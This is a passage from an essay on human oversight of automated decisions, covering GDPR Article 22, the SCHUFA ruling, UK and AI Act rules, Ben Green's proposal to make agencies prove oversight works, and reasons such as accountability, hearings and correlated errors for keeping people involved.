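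The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person, since a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article. The EU's Court of Justice limited this exception in December 2023, in a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had calculated a score for how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank had refused to lend to her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

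The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having someone sign it. But its test concerns only who really makes the decision, not how good the decision is. A high rate of agreement between a bank's staff and a score could mean that the staff never think about the score, or that they have examined it and found it more reliable than their own judgement.

Regulators do enforce Article 22. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data regulators. The Dutch regulator found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has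 appealed and says that it never automated permanent removals and that suspensions were usually brief, according to a Reuters report on Euronext.

Britain has replaced its version of the article. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", according to the new law quoted in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it is applied, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. On that reading, an auditor or someone who hears appeals wouldn't count, because both act after the decision. Someone who sets thresholds probably wouldn't either, because they don't take part in the individual decision.

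The change also makes automated decisions easier to justify. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies may now have less reason to add a token reviewer, but more depends on whether people use their right to challenge a decision. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026 and still called its guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report from that November. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

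The AI Act avoids one of these incentives. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a high-risk system stays in that category even if a person takes part in the decision, so a company can't escape the Act's duties by having someone approve each result (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026).

All three laws describe what a reviewer should be able to do, but none sets a minimum correction rate or requires anyone to measure the rate. The EDPS's 2025 paper, which says it isn't offering a legal interpretation, examines twelve assumptions that could make such rules ineffective. The AI Act addresses several directly, including the assumptions that operators have the tools and authority to override a system and that automation doesn't affect their judgement. It does less about the assumptions that operators will want to challenge the result and that a human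 and a machine together work better than either alone. There is also little evidence that being aware of automation bias leads people to avoid it.

The EDPS mostly supports its argument with failures, which can't show how often oversight fails. Some of its examples concern other problems. Ofqual's advisory group, for example, had no role in individual grades, so its lack of power is evidence about who controlled the policy, not about how well people review a computer's decisions.

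### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Ben Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies from around the world. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes governments more comfortable using inaccurate or unfair algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can then blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

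Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain why one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. If the algorithm is safe only when a reviewer catches its mistakes, the agency would first have to show that reviewers do catch them. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

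The proposal fits the evidence on reviewers better than a general requirement to have a reviewer, because c and w can vary too much between settings to be reasonably assumed. But the proposal could be unfair if it applied only to the new system. Officials who decide alone have seldom had to prove their accuracy, and blocking an imperfect algorithm may leave a worse process in place. A fair test would compare the officials alone, the algorithm alone and the two together.

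A small council may not be able to afford such a test, and a result from another council may not apply to its own staff and cases. Evidence from before adoption also can't show how reviewers behave after a year of mostly correct advice. An agency could partly address these problems by running the algorithm silently alongside existing decisions, then running a limited trial. It could then renew its approval only if the planted errors and back-checks give good results. Public approval could itself become a formality if the people consulted have neither the time nor the data to object.

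### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

There may be good reasons to involve a person in a decision even if doing so doesn't make it more accurate. Each reason places different requirements on the person's role.

Somebody should answer for a decision that takes away a person's benefits or liberty, but it is only fair to blame them if they could have found out that the decision was wrong and changed it. Nominal review doesn't meet this condition, and may be worse than no review, because it assigns the blame to someone who had little control. The responsible person doesn't need to approve every case. A named official who chose the system, set its threshold and can switch it off has more control over its mistakes than a clerk who signs a thousand results a day, so the official is a better person to hold to account.

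People also have a claim to be heard. Someone facing a serious decision may want to explain a gap in their records, or may think it wrong for an institution to decide their case without listening. Meeting that claim requires a person who hears the explanation while it can still affect the outcome, has the power to act on it and gives reasons that respond to it. A doctor who signs refusals in batches does none of these things. An appeal may be enough when the dispute is over an unpaid bill, but a hearing held after someone has spent a month in detention comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

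Organisations can't tell whether people have influence over a decision by asking whether they felt heard, because a chance to comment can make a procedure seem fairer even when the comments change nothing. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, and others only afterwards, when it was too late to change it. Students who commented afterwards considered the procedure less fair than those who commented before, but fairer than those who had no chance to comment.

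Another reason is that software can repeat one mistake in a huge number of cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme often calculated debts as if people had earned their annual income evenly through the year, which produced false debts for those with irregular work. A judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Different officials would also have made mistakes, but probably not the same one in every case.

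The risk is greatest when many organisations use the same system. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one reliable borrower in 100,000 will be refused by all five. If they all rely on the same score, one in ten will. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary algorithms are especially troubling because they can shut a person out everywhere for no good reason.

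Human reviewers protect against a score's mistakes only if they judge independently, because those who defer to the score repeat them. Independent judgments also vary, which gives a rejected borrower another chance elsewhere but means that similar people get different answers. An auditor who can compare thousands of cases and suspend the system is better placed to stop a mistake like Robodebt's than someone who reviews one file at a time and may never see the pattern.

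Finally, a person may recognise a situation that the designers never imagined. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula might give a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema on a particular night, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. To help in such cases, a reviewer needs access to facts outside the system's data and permission to depart from its answer. The reviewer also has to see the unusual case, which won't happen if the system alone selects the cases for review.

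Meehl was also wary of giving people too much freedom to make exceptions, because they tend to treat too many cases as exceptional. Most of the bail judges who overrode risk scores made their decisions worse, although some evidently knew something useful. An organisation can still allow exceptions while requiring reviewers to record the unusual fact behind each one, then check later whether exceptions of that kind were right.
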